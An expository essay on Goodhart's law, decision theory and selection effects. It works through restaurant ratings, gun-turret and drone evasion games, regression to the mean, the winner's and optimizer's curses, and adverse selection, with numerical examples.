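# When choosing an option changes how good it is: Goodhart effects, adversaries and decision theory

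## What it means for a choice to change the value of what is chosen

Most methods of choosing estimate how good each option is, then take the one with the highest estimate. They assume that a road, a fund or a medical treatment is worth the same whether or not anyone picks it, which is often false. Picking an option can wear it out or improve it, and an opponent can foresee the pick and prepare for it. In other cases the pick changes nothing but reveals a fact about the option that the estimate had left out. Economists, game theorists and decision theorists have each studied parts of this problem. It is best known as Goodhart's law, although the usual form of that law covers something slightly different.

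Suppose a diner loves a small restaurant because it is quiet, and recommends it to everyone. They all come, and it stops being quiet. The advice was bad even if the diner had judged the restaurant correctly.

Something close to this happened to Stanich's, a burger restaurant in Portland, Oregon. *I Found the Best Burger Place in America* (2018) recounts how the food writer Kevin Alexander ate 330 burgers in 30 cities and named Stanich's cheeseburger the best in America. One-off "burger tourists" overran the restaurant, according to Nieman Lab's *I often think about our duty to warn*, and the owner spoke of a five-hour wait. Stanich's closed five months after the award, and the interviewer in NPR's *Finding, Then Killing, America's Best Burger Joint* (2018) asked Alexander about the critic's part in the closure. The owner also had unrelated personal troubles, so it is hard to know how much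 the crowds contributed.

Three numbers help to keep such cases straight. An option is anything the chooser can pick, and each option has:

- an estimate, *u*, which is the value it appears to have before the choice, by whatever measure the chooser uses;
- an unchosen value, *v*₀, which is the value it would deliver if the fact of its being chosen made no difference;
- a delivered value, *v*₁, which is the value it in fact delivers once someone has chosen it.

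In the restaurant example, the unchosen value *v*₀ is how good a guest's evening there would be if the recommendation had never circulated. The guest still eats there, but nobody has reacted to the recommendation.

The disappointment, *u* minus *v*₁, then splits into two parts:

$$u - v_1 = (u - v_0) + (v_0 - v_1)$$

The first bracket is the selection error: the chooser picked an option whose estimate was too high. The second is the loss caused by being chosen. (The effect of choice is the same quantity with the sign reversed, *v*₁ − *v*₀, so a loss is a negative effect.)

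Suppose the diner rates the restaurant 9 out of 10 after a single visit, on a good night. An ordinary evening there is worth 8, but this falls to 5 after the recommendation spreads. Of the 4-point shortfall, 1 point is selection error and 3 points are the loss from being chosen. More visits before recommending the restaurant would have removed the selection error, but no number of visits would have reduced the loss from being chosen, because the restaurant would still have been quiet on every one of them.

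The second bracket can also be negative. A dance hall might look like a 9 and be a 7 on a quiet night, but become a 9 once the recommendation fills it. Its shortfall is zero because the gain of 2 from being chosen cancels the selection error of 2. Someone who checked only whether the hall lived up to its rating would conclude that the rating had been accurate.

The identity is arithmetic and holds for any numbers, but nobody observes *v*₀ for an option that someone has chosen. The usual remedy is to look at similar options that nobody chose. Sands (2025), in *Double‐edged stars*, did this for the Michelin Guide's entry into New York City, using two decades of openings and closings among the city's elite restaurants. Restaurants that earned a star were more likely to close than those that did not, even allowing for location, price and cuisine, and 40% of those starred between 2005 and 2014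 had closed by the end of 2019, according to The Week (2024). The unstarred restaurants are a rough stand-in for *v*₀, and how good a stand-in they are depends on why the inspectors passed them over.

### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

In the early 1970s central banks began to steer by monetary targets. Each country tended to pick the monetary aggregate (a particular way of counting the money in circulation) that had so far shown the most stable relationship with nominal incomes. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In a first-person account reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), the economist Charles Goodhart recalled that some decline was to be expected after the oil shock, but that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the aggregates the banks had chosen as targets. This led Goodhart to remark, at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, that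 "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". Goodhart meant it as a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation.

Both bracketed terms of the identity could have contributed there. A bank that picks the aggregate with the most stable record out of several will tend to pick one whose record was partly luck, and that aggregate's stability will tend to decline the most afterwards even if nobody acts on it. But luck alone would not usually leave the chosen aggregate less stable than the ones the bank passed over, so if that happened, targeting it probably caused part of the decline.

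The popular version came later and from outside economics. Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, wrote that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". A year later the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, discussing examination results, produced the wording most people now quote. Parker, Parsons and Azevedo's *Goodhart’s Law* gives it as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Both versions allow that the original regularity was real. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart’s Law?*, stressed that such regularities can be genuine and still depend heavily on the institutions in place when the data were collected.

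In 2017 Scott Garrabrant proposed that the name "Goodhart's law" covers at least four different mechanisms. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) described them more formally, and *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) supplied some of the plainer examples. Throughout, the "proxy" is what the chooser can measure and the "goal" is what the chooser wants.

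- **Regressional.** The proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so whoever selects for a high proxy selects for high noise as well. A coach who drafts basketball players on height alone will get a team that plays worse than its height suggested.
- **Extremal.** Selecting hard for the proxy leads into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Wind speed changes with height in one way near the ground and in another above the atmospheric boundary layer, so a rule learned low down fails higher up.
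- **Causal.** Somebody acts on the proxy directly, and the goal does not follow because the correlation never ran through that path. Carrying an umbrella does not make it rain.
- **Adversarial.** Other agents with goals of their own learn what the proxy is and exploit it. In a perhaps apocryphal story from colonial India, the British paid a bounty for dead cobras, people bred cobras to collect it, and the country ended up with more snakes than before.

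People easily mistake extremal failure for a case where choosing an option made it worse. Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal failure into two kinds. In the first, the chooser's model was a simplification that fitted well enough in the observed range, as a straight line fits a short stretch of a curve. In the second, the model was right for the observed range, but the world works differently beyond it.

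*Against Proxy Optimization*, by Neth, illustrates the idea with a small numerical model. Someone cares about happiness *x* and beauty *y*, and values any state of the world at *x* + *y*. Resources are limited, so only states with 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20 are possible, and neither quantity can drop below zero. Beauty is hard to measure, so this person maximises *x* alone. They start at *x* = 3 and *y* = 3, with a true value of 6. These values don't use all the available resources. If the optimiser uses the spare resources first, *x* rises to about 3.58 without lowering *y*, and the true value rises to 6.58. After that, each increase in *x* reduces *y* by a larger amount. At *x* = 4, *y* can be at most 2, and the total is back to 6. When *y* reaches zero, *x* is about 4.25, and so is the total. The best possible state has both quantities near 3.32 and a total of about 6.64.

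So a mild push on the proxy helped and a hard push did harm. A hard push need not do harm overall, since Neth notes that the same end point is a small improvement on a start at *x* = 2 and *y* = 2, which is worth 4. But the state with all happiness and no beauty was already worth 4.25 before anyone moved towards it, and choosing it did not make it worse. In the identity, the whole shortfall is therefore in *u* − *v*₀.

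### A bad measure and a changed option

The same is true of regressional failure, because the tall player was never as good as their height suggested. Manheim and Garrabrant similarly say that regressional and extremal failures require only selection, while causal failure requires someone to intervene.

Only some causal and adversarial failures are cases where choosing an option changes its value. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples of causal failure, a teacher alters the grades. The grades stop measuring learning, but the pupils know exactly what they knew before. In another, a planner uses a wind model to site windmills and builds so many in one area that they change the wind, so choosing the site makes the site itself worse. The four-part taxonomy sorts failures by how the proxy diverges from the goal, which is a separate question from whether the chosen option has changed.

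*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* proposes dropping the regressional kind altogether. Its argument is that a seven-foot player is still better on average than a shorter one, so height is as good, or as poor, a measure after the draft as before, and the relationship hasn't collapsed. This seems right as a reading of Goodhart's sentence. It is also a good reason to keep regressional error separate from cases where choosing an option changes it, because regressional error occurs wherever a measure is imperfect, which includes nearly all of those cases.

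Most writing on Goodhart's law holds the goal fixed. Manheim and Garrabrant say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse. In their formal model, each state of the world has one value, regardless of how it was selected. Neth's model makes the same assumption. In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski says that in ordinary search, what one looks at now does not change how good any option will be later, and sets aside searches whose objective depends on the choices made as "weird decision theory cases". The recommended restaurant is a similar case from everyday life.

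One objection to this distinction is that a quiet restaurant and a restaurant that everyone has just heard about are two different states of the world, each with its own fixed value, so a chooser who estimated the value of the second would not be surprised. That is formally correct. Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* discusses this point as "non-interference failure", in which an agent's causal model would have been accurate if the agent's own action had not interfered through a side channel that the model left out. It adds that, strictly, no action can break a complete model, so a model that looks broken was missing something. The missing piece is left out because estimates nearly always come from watching options that nobody, or far fewer people, had yet chosen, which makes them estimates of *v*₀, while the chooser receives *v*₁.

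### Observing and intervening

Two quantities correlate when knowing one helps to predict the other. Conditional probability puts a number on this. The probability of B given A is the share of the A cases in which B also holds:

$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(A)}$$

Suppose it rains in a town on 30 days out of 100. People carry umbrellas on 30 days, and it rains on 24 of those, so the probability of rain given umbrellas is 80%. On the other 70 days it rains 6 times, or about 9% of the time. Someone indoors who sees umbrellas in the street should therefore expect rain.

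Now suppose the mayor orders everyone to carry an umbrella every day. It still rains on 30 days in 100. The mayor has intervened, which means setting a variable from outside so that it no longer depends on what used to determine it (here, the forecast and the look of the sky). Statisticians often write the probability of rain under this order as P(rain | do(umbrellas)), which is 30%, to distinguish it from P(rain | umbrellas), which is 80%. Choosing which of the two a decision-maker needs takes some knowledge of what causes what, which data on umbrellas and rain alone can't provide.

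Conditional probability has another problem when the event is the chooser's own act. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a chooser who is already certain they won't take an option assigns that act probability zero, so the formula gives 0/0. The question of how things would go "given that I choose this" then has no answer, although it still seems to make sense to ask what would happen if they did choose it.

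### Three ways to link a choice and a value

Suppose the records show that chosen options do worse than similar ones that nobody chose. At least three arrangements would produce that pattern.

Choosing an option may cause its value to change. A star brings a restaurant crowds with higher expectations, and the landlord notices and raises the rent. None of this would have happened without the star, so the star caused the loss, *v*₀ − *v*₁.

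A forecast of the choice may also change the option's value. For example, a landlord might hear that inspectors like a restaurant and raise its rent before they decide whether to give it a star. The star can't have caused the increase, which came first. But restaurants that are about to win a star will still pay more rent than others, and the more accurate the landlord's guesses, the stronger the correlation. Opponents also act on forecasts when they must commit early, such as when they decide which of two roads a gun turret should cover before the traveller sets out. Whether such a loss counts as due to the choice depends on what one holds fixed when imagining a different choice. Decision theorists have argued over this since 1969, mostly using Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills boxes according to what it expects the chooser to take.

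In the third arrangement, a common cause affects both the choice and the value of what is chosen. An ambitious chef may cook food that wins stars and also run a kitchen that loses money. The star then has no effect on the restaurant, so *v*₁ equals *v*₀, but starred restaurants still close more often. Anyone surprised by the closures had estimated the restaurants' value without accounting for what a star indicates about the chef.

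The closure rate among New York's starred restaurants fits all three, and a chef deciding whether to seek a star would want to know which one applies. Staying out of the guide might save the restaurant if the star does the damage, but would change nothing if ambition does. Sands reports that stars intensified bargaining problems with landlords, suppliers and employees, which favours the star as the cause, though an ambitious restaurant could well have had trouble with its suppliers without one.

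## The gun turret that covers one of two roads

Suppose a traveller has to take one of two roads, and a gun turret is equally likely to cover the left or the right. The gun kills anyone on the road it covers and can't reach the other. Before the traveller sets out, a scout reports which road is clear, and such reports are right 80% of the time. The traveller can follow the report, defy it by taking the other road, or ignore it and toss a coin. The best choice depends on what determines which road the gun covers.

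If the gun never moves, following the report gives an 80% chance of survival, tossing a coin gives 50% and going against the report gives 20%. For the recommended road, the estimate *u*, the unchosen value *v*₀ and the delivered value *v*₁ are all 0.8. One follower in five still dies, which is the rate they should have expected.

### A turret that reacts

Now suppose the crew watches the roads. Once the traveller has set out, the crew turns the gun onto the road they took, in time to hit them, with probability *q*. To survive, the traveller needs a road that was clear to begin with and a gun that fails to arrive:

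- following the report gives 0.8(1 − *q*);
- tossing a coin gives 0.5(1 − *q*);
- defying the report gives 0.2(1 − *q*).

If *q* is 0.6, these come to 32%, 20% and 8%. At every *q* below 1, people who follow the report survive 1.6 times as often as people who toss a coin. A coin toss would give a 50% chance of survival if the gun stayed put, but this crew goes after whichever road the coin picks. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the crew doesn't need to predict the choice.

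A better scout would not help much either. The recommended road has an unchosen value of 0.8, and choosing it lowers that by 0.48, to 0.32. A scout who was never wrong would raise survival only from 32% to 40%, whereas halving *q* would raise it to 56%.

A traveller can lower *q* by crossing quickly. If the roads lie 90 degrees apart and the gun turns at 30 degrees a second, it needs three seconds to swing from one to the other. A traveller who crosses the exposed stretch in two seconds is across before the gun arrives. If the crossing takes five seconds, the crew can take up to two seconds to notice and still get a shot. Smoke or darkness also helps, by making the crew notice later.

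A feint can improve the traveller's chances further by exploiting the crew's reactions. The traveller starts down the road that the scout believes the gun covers, stays out of range, and then doubles back to the recommended one. Suppose the crew has time to turn the gun only once, and falls for the feint with probability *q*. The recommended road was already clear in 80% of cases, and in the other 20% the feint draws the gun away with probability *q*. The chance of survival is therefore 0.8 + 0.2*q*, or 92% when *q* is 0.6. The feint stops working once the crew learns to wait for the second move.

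*Selection vs Control* describes a heat-seeking missile that gets only one path, and each turn it makes changes which turns it can make later. The feinting traveller is in the same position. The first move takes a road that is bad by any estimate, and it is worth making only because of how it affects the second move.

Engineers have studied a physical version of the problem. Biediger, Popov and Becker (2021), in *The Pursuit and Evasion of Drones Attacking an Automated Turret*, model a turret that instantly destroys whatever it points at but has a limited turning speed. Such turrets cost several million dollars each, and the drones attacking them less than $1,000. A drone that gets close enough can circle the turret faster than the gun can turn. The radius within which this is possible is the drone's speed divided by the gun's turning rate in radians per second. For a drone flying at 5 metres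 a second and a gun turning at 115 degrees a second, the radius is only about 2.5 metres, so the outcome depends almost entirely on whether a drone can get that close.

By their formulas, a single drone that starts directly behind the gun can reach the circle from about 11.5 metres away. With two drones, the distance grows to almost 16 metres. One flies a slanting path that makes the gun turn a long way before firing, while the other moves to the opposite side and then heads in. The time the turret spends on the drone it has chosen makes the other drone more dangerous. So a choice can change the value of the remaining options as well as the one taken.

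Adding more drones helps the attacker less than one might expect. If all the drones fly straight in over flat ground, the gun turns at most a full circle, which takes about 3.1 seconds, however many there are. If they can also come from above, the total turning grows with the square root of their number, so quadrupling the drones only about doubles the turning time. Hills that hide the approach may help more, because they shorten the distance a drone must fly in view of the gun.

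In simulations by Biediger and colleagues, whether dodging helped depended on the drones' route. When drones heading straight for the turret swerved hard away from the barrel, they mostly steered themselves away from the target, and the attack did worse. Some swerving helped when they headed for the space directly above the turret, where the gun can't follow them.

Their analysis also includes a turret that always turns to the nearest drone. In this case the drones can predict the turret's choices, and four of them can space themselves to make it turn through about 337 degrees to hit them all, when a better order would need about 202.

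### A turret that predicts

Now suppose that the gun turns too slowly to catch anyone who has already set out. The crew has to aim it beforehand, so it intercepts the scout's report. It covers the recommended road with probability *q* and otherwise leaves the gun where it was.

Following the report gives 0.8(1 − *q*), exactly as it did against the reacting turret. Defying it now works far better. If the crew has acted on the report, the other road is certainly clear, and if not, it is clear in 20% of cases:

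$$q + 0.2(1-q) = 0.2 + 0.8q$$

Choosing by coin toss gives a 50% chance of taking the clear road, whatever *q* is. One road is always clear and stays clear, so the chances of taking it by following and by defying add up to 1, and the coin gives their average. When *q* is 0.6, following gives a 32% chance and defying gives 68%.

A traveller who follows the report survives with probability 0.8(1 − *q*), which falls to the coin's 0.5 when *q* = 0.375. Below that, the traveller should keep following the scout's report even though the crew is listening. If the crew acts on one report in five, for example, followers still survive 64% of the time. Above 0.375, tossing a coin is better than following the report, and taking the opposite road is better still.

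So for a traveller who knows *q*, the coin is never better than the best of the other two policies. It becomes useful when the crew can learn. If the crew hear that travellers now defy the report, they will cover the road that the scout did *not* recommend. A crew that always did this would kill every defier, and anyone who followed the report would live. Travellers could go back to following the report, but a crew that expected this would switch back too. The coin gives a 50% chance of survival wherever the gun points, so the crew can't gain by adapting to it unless they can foresee how it lands. Game theorists call this kind of randomising a mixed strategy. Philosophers discuss a similar problem in the puzzle Death in Damascus, where a traveller's choice of either city is evidence that Death is waiting there.

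Like the landlord who raises the rent before the inspectors decide, the crew acts first, so nothing the traveller does on the day will move the gun. A single traveller can therefore benefit by defying the report while everyone else follows it. The crew is responding to the rule that travellers generally use to choose a road based on the report, and will keep doing so as long as most of them follow that rule.

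Hespanha's *Application and Value of Deception* solves a closely related game in which the opponent can also tamper with the report. A defender divides three units between two targets and may leave one unit visible. An attacker then strikes one of the targets. The attacker can be "naive" and avoid the target where a unit is visible, practise "counter-deception" and strike that target, or be "blind" and ignore what they see. When the defender controls everything the attacker sees, the attacker gains nothing from looking and may as well flip a coin.

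The attacker's sensors may sometimes detect camouflaged units. Hespanha calls them trustworthy if they are at least as likely to detect two hidden units at the strong target as one unit left in the open at the weak one. The attacker should believe trustworthy sensors. Suppose they detect three hidden units 60% of the time, and smaller groups offer little protection, so the defender keeps all three together. The attacker avoids the defence in those 60% of cases and guesses in the rest, so it runs into the defence only 20% of the time. It would do equally well with the scout's 80% accurate report against a gun that never moves.

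Sensors that the defender can fool may still be useful to the attacker, because to fool them the defender has to leave a unit at the weak target as bait, which leaves one unit fewer at the strong target. If two units protect a target badly, the defender should bluff only some of the time. The attacker should then still believe the sensors some of the time, rather than ignore them completely just because the defender could tamper with them.

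### Anti-aircraft guns and pilots who dodge

An anti-aircraft gunner can see where the aircraft is but has to aim at where it will be, because the shell takes time to arrive. The gunner's reaction therefore depends on a prediction. Washburn (1971), in *An Introduction to Evasion Games*, remarks that "Predictor" would be an equally good name for any attacker whose weapon takes time to deliver.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, worked on this problem during the Second World War. *Wiener-Process-Type Evasive Aircraft Actions are Indeed Optimal Against Anti-Aircraft Guns* (Kreinovich and Kosheleva, 2015) reports that Wiener and Julian Bigelow, a pilot by training, set up a flight simulator and recorded evasive flight paths. When the simulated aircraft could move without restriction, the paths resembled Brownian motion, the random movement of a speck of dust in water.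 Each change of position was equally likely to go in any direction and was independent of earlier changes. When the aircraft could not change its velocity abruptly, the changes in velocity followed the same pattern.

Wiener and Bigelow used these statistics to design a controller that would aim as well as possible, on average, against such a pilot. It improved the guns' efficiency by only a few percent, and nobody put it into service. A small gain is about what one should expect if pilots really flew like this, because a predictor can extend the aircraft's present course but can do little with changes that don't depend on the past. Similar controllers did very well elsewhere, on things that weren't trying to evade them.

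Kreinovich and Kosheleva also argue that the pilots could not have dodged better. By the time the shell arrives, the aircraft could be anywhere within some disc. A gunner who knows the pilot's habits will aim where the aircraft is most likely to be, so the pilot does best by making every point equally likely. The chance of a hit is then the area the shell destroys divided by the area of the disc. If a shell is lethal within 20 metres and the aircraft can shift by up to 200 metres, the chance of a hit is 1 in 100.

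This argument treats the shell's flight as a single step, which makes dodging look easier than it is. Washburn considers a target that doesn't know when the bomb will fall and so must be unpredictable all the time, such as a train that can run either way along a track at any speed up to a limit. If the train keeps each random speed for as long as a bomb takes to fall, the bomber can wait until just after a change, measure the new speed, and work out where the train will be. If it changes speed very often, the random moves cancel out and the train hardly goes anywhere.

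Suppose the bomb destroys half of the stretch that the train could reach. If the train's position were perfectly unpredictable, the bomber would have a 50% chance of a hit. When Washburn has the train reverse direction at random moments, the lowest chance it can achieve is about two thirds, which takes an average of 2.3 reversals while the bomb falls. An anti-aircraft gunner is less able to exploit patterns in the target's movement than a bomber with a single bomb, because the gun fires repeatedly, at times that depend little on what the target is doing.

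In the 1950s, Isaacs and others at the RAND Corporation imagined a version simple enough to check by hand, in which a bomber tries to hit a ship that hops one space left or right at each step. If the bomber knows every position except the latest, the ship should toss a coin for each hop, and the bomber will hit it half the time. A ship that went left 60% of the time would give the bomber a 60% chance. This is the same as the problem with two roads. But if the bomber's information is two hops old, tossing a coin for every hop is no longer the best plan. Two hops cancel half the time, so the bomber can aim at the ship's old position and still hit half the time. The ship does better to reverse direction on only about 38% of its hops, which lowers the bomber's chance to about 38%.

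Anti-aircraft guns did better against targets that did not dodge. According to the Computer History Museum's *Ready. Aim. Fire*, the M9 director, a wartime computer that aimed these guns, was especially successful against the German V-1, an early cruise missile. It probably helped that the V-1 had no pilot to steer it away from fire.

### Fog on one road

In the last version there is no scout, and neither side watches the other. Each morning fog settles on one of the two roads. Fog hides travellers, so 80% of them take the foggy road. The turret crew wants to hide from aircraft, so it sets up on the foggy road on 80% of mornings. Given where the fog is, the traveller and the crew decide independently.

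The crew and the traveller end up on the same road if both go into the fog (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both avoid it (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). This happens on 68% of mornings, so only 32% of travellers survive. A traveller who tossed a coin would survive 50% of the time, and one who knew the crew preferred fog and took the other road would survive 80% of the time.

The foggy road is worth 0.2 whether or not anyone takes it, so choosing it causes none of the loss, as with the ambitious chef's restaurant.

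The records could still suggest otherwise, especially if they leave out the fog. Suppose the fog settles on the left and right roads equally often, and a clerk writes down only which road each traveller took and whether they lived. On each road, 32% of travellers survived. But if someone ordered every traveller to go left each morning, half of them would survive. In the notation for interventions, P(survive | left) is 32% and P(survive | do(left)) is 50%. The travellers and the crew tend to pick the same road because they respond to the fog in the same way, but the clerk might well conclude that the crew aims at whichever road a traveller takes.

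### The same deaths, different remedies

Out of every 100 travellers who make the usual choice (following the report or heading for the fog), 32 survive when *q* is 0.6. This is true for the reacting turret, the predicting turret and the fog. The table shows what happens to travellers who choose differently.

| What puts the gun there | Usual choice | Coin toss | Opposite of the usual choice | A better remedy |
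|---|---|---|---|---|
| The crew reacts to the traveller | 32% | 20% | 8% | Cross faster, hide or feint |
| The crew predicts from the report | 32% | 50% | 68%, until the crew adapts | Keep the report from the crew (80%) |
| Fog attracts both | 32% | 50% | 68% | Take the road without fog (80%) |

A remedy for one of these cases can be useless or harmful in another. Encrypting the scout's messages restores the 80% against a crew that reads them, but doesn't help against a crew that watches the road. Running faster helps only if the gun turns after the traveller sets out. A traveller who responds to the 32% by tossing a coin gains 18 points in two of the cases and loses 12 in the other.

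By flipping coins to choose their road, a few travellers could find out whether the crew is reacting. Their survival rate would fall to 20% if it is and rise to 50% if it isn't. They could not tell a predicting crew from the fog, because survival rates are the same in both cases for every choice the travellers have tried so far. The difference would appear only if most travellers changed their habits and kept to the new ones. In the fog, they could go against their inclination every morning and 68% would keep surviving, because the crew is thinking about aircraft. A predicting crew would start losing targets, notice why, and move the gun.

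## When the chosen option disappoints but has not changed

Often a chosen option turns out worse than it looked even though choosing it did not change it. Its delivered value *v*₁ equals its unchosen value *v*₀, so the whole shortfall is selection error. These cases are easy to mistake for cases where choosing an option makes it worse, because in both the option looks good before someone picks it and worse afterwards.

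### Regression to the mean

Suppose the estimate of each option is its unchosen value plus some noise:

$$u = v_0 + e$$

Across the options, *v*₀ has a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean μ and variance τ². The noise *e* is also normal, with mean zero and variance σ², and doesn't depend on *v*₀. What value should a chooser expect from an option with a given estimate?

Let *k* be the share of the variance in the estimates that comes from real differences between the options:

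$$k = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

Now consider the quantity *v*₀ − *ku*. Its covariance with *u* is τ² − *k*(τ² + σ²), which is zero. For jointly normal variables, zero covariance means independence, so the average of *v*₀ − *ku* is the same at every value of *u*, namely (1 − *k*)μ. Rearranging gives

$$E[v_0 \mid u] = \mu + k(u - \mu)$$

The chooser should therefore pull each estimate part of the way back towards the mean, a correction that statisticians call shrinkage. If *k* is 0.5, options that look 20 points better than average are on average only 10 points better, a drop known as regression to the mean.

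Suppose ten options are all worth exactly 50, and the estimates of their worth have independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 10. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen option will have an average estimate of 65.4 but deliver 50. Because the options don't differ in true worth, *k* is zero, and the formula correctly gives 50 for each of them. The chooser is disappointed but has lost nothing, since the other nine would also have delivered 50.

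If the options' true values do differ, say with a standard deviation of 10, then *k* is 0.5 and the estimates have a standard deviation of about 14.1. The highest of ten estimates now averages 71.8, and the option chosen is worth 60.9 on average. That is 10.9 points less than estimated, but choosing the highest estimate was still clearly right, because a random pick would have averaged only 50.

### The winner's curse and the optimizer's curse

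In an auction, the noise is in the rival bidders' estimates. Suppose ten companies bid for an oil field that would be worth $100 million to any of them. Each bids its own estimate, which is unbiased and has a standard deviation of $10 million. The winner will pay $115.4 million on average, because the company that overestimates the most wins. This overpayment is called the winner's curse. To break even on average, all ten would have to bid $15.4 million below their estimates. With two bidders, $5.6 million would be enough. A bidder facing more competitors should therefore allow for a larger error, although competition also tempts bidders to bid higher.

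A single decision-maker comparing many options has the same problem. James Smith and Robert Winkler named it the optimizer's curse in 2006. By their figures, the expected disappointment when all the options are equally good is 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.03 with four (reproduced in Ben-Haim, *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, 2019).

Ben-Haim also gives a short proof that doesn't need normal distributions. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is no higher, so its error (estimate minus true value) is at least as large. If the estimates are unbiased, the best option's error averages zero, so the chosen option's error must average zero or more.

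Expected disappointment is greatest when the options are equally good. If the true values of three options are spaced one standard deviation of the estimation noise apart, the chooser picks the best one 73% of the time. *Correction to: “The Optimizer’s Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives the expected disappointment in this case as 0.54 standard deviations, replacing their original figure of 0.22, which came from a simulation error. When the spacing is three standard deviations, the chooser picks the best option 98% of the time and the expected disappointment is nearly zero.

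The curse is also smaller when the options share errors. Suppose two plans for an oil field are equally good, and each is as likely to look too good as too bad. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one plan looks too good, and the chooser will then pick one that does. But if both errors come from the same guess about how much oil is in the ground, both plans look too good half the time and too bad the other half, so choosing between them adds no bias.

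*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, stresses that decisions made by optimising may be perfectly good, despite the word "curse", and that the error is using the winners' estimates to judge how well things will go.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. The chooser starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the true values before seeing the estimates, then shrinks each estimate toward the prior's mean and picks the option with the highest corrected value. This lowers expectations without changing the choice when every estimate is equally noisy, but it can also change the choice when some are noisier than others. Suppose the options' true values average 50 with a standard deviation of 10. Option A is estimated at 70, with a noise standard deviation of 5, and option B at 75, with a noise standard deviation of 20. Shrinkage lowers A to 66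 and B to 55, so the chooser should take A.

This correction is only as good as the prior. If the chooser assumes that the options' true values have a standard deviation of 10 when all ten are in fact worth 50, they will shrink the winner's estimate from 65.4 to 57.7 and still be disappointed by 7.7 points. Ben-Haim objects that it may be unclear where the prior should come from.

Companies that run many experiments can correct for this, because past experiments show how large the effects of such changes usually are. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) discusses online platforms that use the same experiments to choose which changes to adopt and to measure their effects. This makes the measured gains too large, especially when the data are noisy, the bar for adoption is high and the true effects are small. In simulations and evaluations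 at Meta, Mudd and colleagues (2026) found that their shrinkage method reduced this bias more than existing methods did, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong. But someone making a one-off choice between unfamiliar options has no record of similar experiments to use.

Ben-Haim suggests a method that needs no prior. The chooser sets the lowest outcome they would accept, then picks the option whose estimate could be wrong by the largest multiple of its typical error before the outcome falls below that level. If the lowest acceptable outcome is 60, A's estimate could be wrong by twice its typical error and B's by only three quarters of its own, so A is again the better choice. If it is 70, B is better because A leaves no margin for error. The chooser must still judge how large each option's errors tend to be.

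### Why is this option still available?

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described how sellers of goods such as used cars often know more about them than buyers do. A buyer should therefore be pessimistic about any car whose owner is willing to sell it.

Suppose the cars in a town are worth anything from $0 to $10,000 to their owners, spread evenly, and each would be worth 20% more to a buyer. The average car would then be worth $6,000 to a buyer. But if the buyer offers $5,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will accept. Those cars are worth $2,500 on average to their owners and $3,000 to the buyer. Cutting the offer to $3,000 doesn't help, because the cars on sale are then worth only $1,800 on average to the buyer. At every price up to $10,000, the buyer gets an average of 60 cents of value per dollar, so nobody buys, even though every car would be worth more to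 a buyer. Economists call this adverse selection.

Similar reasoning applies to a restaurant that has free tables on a busy evening. Say half the restaurants in a district are good, and a good one has a table free 20% of the time and a bad one 80% of the time. If a diner finds a free table, the chance that the restaurant is good is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8), or 20%. The diner's choice didn't make the cooking worse. The estimate of 50% was too high because it left out what other diners knew. If the diner had booked at random a week earlier, before the good places filled up, the chance of getting a good restaurant would have been 50%.

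In the standard sense of "adverse selection", one party to a deal has information that the other lacks, and as a result some deals that would benefit both don't happen. People sometimes extend the name to cases like this, or to an empty carriage on a packed train, but an economist could fairly object. Nobody is selling the seat in the empty carriage, and passengers can see that the carriage is empty before they get in. A cinema that sells unlimited passes at a price based on the average filmgoer fits the definition much better, because its customers know how often they plan to come.

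An option's availability is not always evidence against it. A carton of milk is on the shelf because the shop restocks it, not because better-informed shoppers refused it. Even when availability is evidence against an option, the option may still be worth taking, just as a mediocre dinner is usually better than none.

Selection by other people can also be good news if they want the same things as the chooser. In *Adverse and Advantageous Selection in the Laboratory*, Ali, Mihm and colleagues (2021) tested whether people allow for both favorable and unfavorable selection. In their main experiment, 86 subjects voted in pairs between a safe option and a risky one. The safe option paid each player $12 in some rounds and $16 in others. The risky option paid each player either $10 or $20, with equal probability, but went ahead only if both voted for it. Both players would receive the same amount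 from it in "aligned" rounds, while in "opposed" rounds one would get $20 and the other $10.

One player knew how the risky option would turn out, and the other knew only whether the round was aligned or opposed. The uninformed player's vote matters only when the informed player votes for the risky option. A self-interested informed player does that only when the risky option pays them $20. In an aligned round the uninformed player will then get $20 too, so they should vote for the risky option. In an opposed round they will get $10, so they should vote for the safe option. The subjects also played a version where neither player knew the outcome, so the other player's vote carried no information. The table gives the share of uninformed players who voted for the risky option.

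| Safe payment | Interests | Other player informed | Neither informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12 | Opposed | 47.7% | 77.9% |
| $12 | Aligned | 86.0% | 88.4% |
| $16 | Opposed | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| $16 | Aligned | 32.6% | 8.1% |

People respond to what the other player's vote implies, but many don't respond enough. Only about 21% made the predicted choice in all four rounds. People responded better to bad news than to good news, with 52% choosing the safe option in both opposed rounds and 30% choosing the risky option in both aligned rounds.

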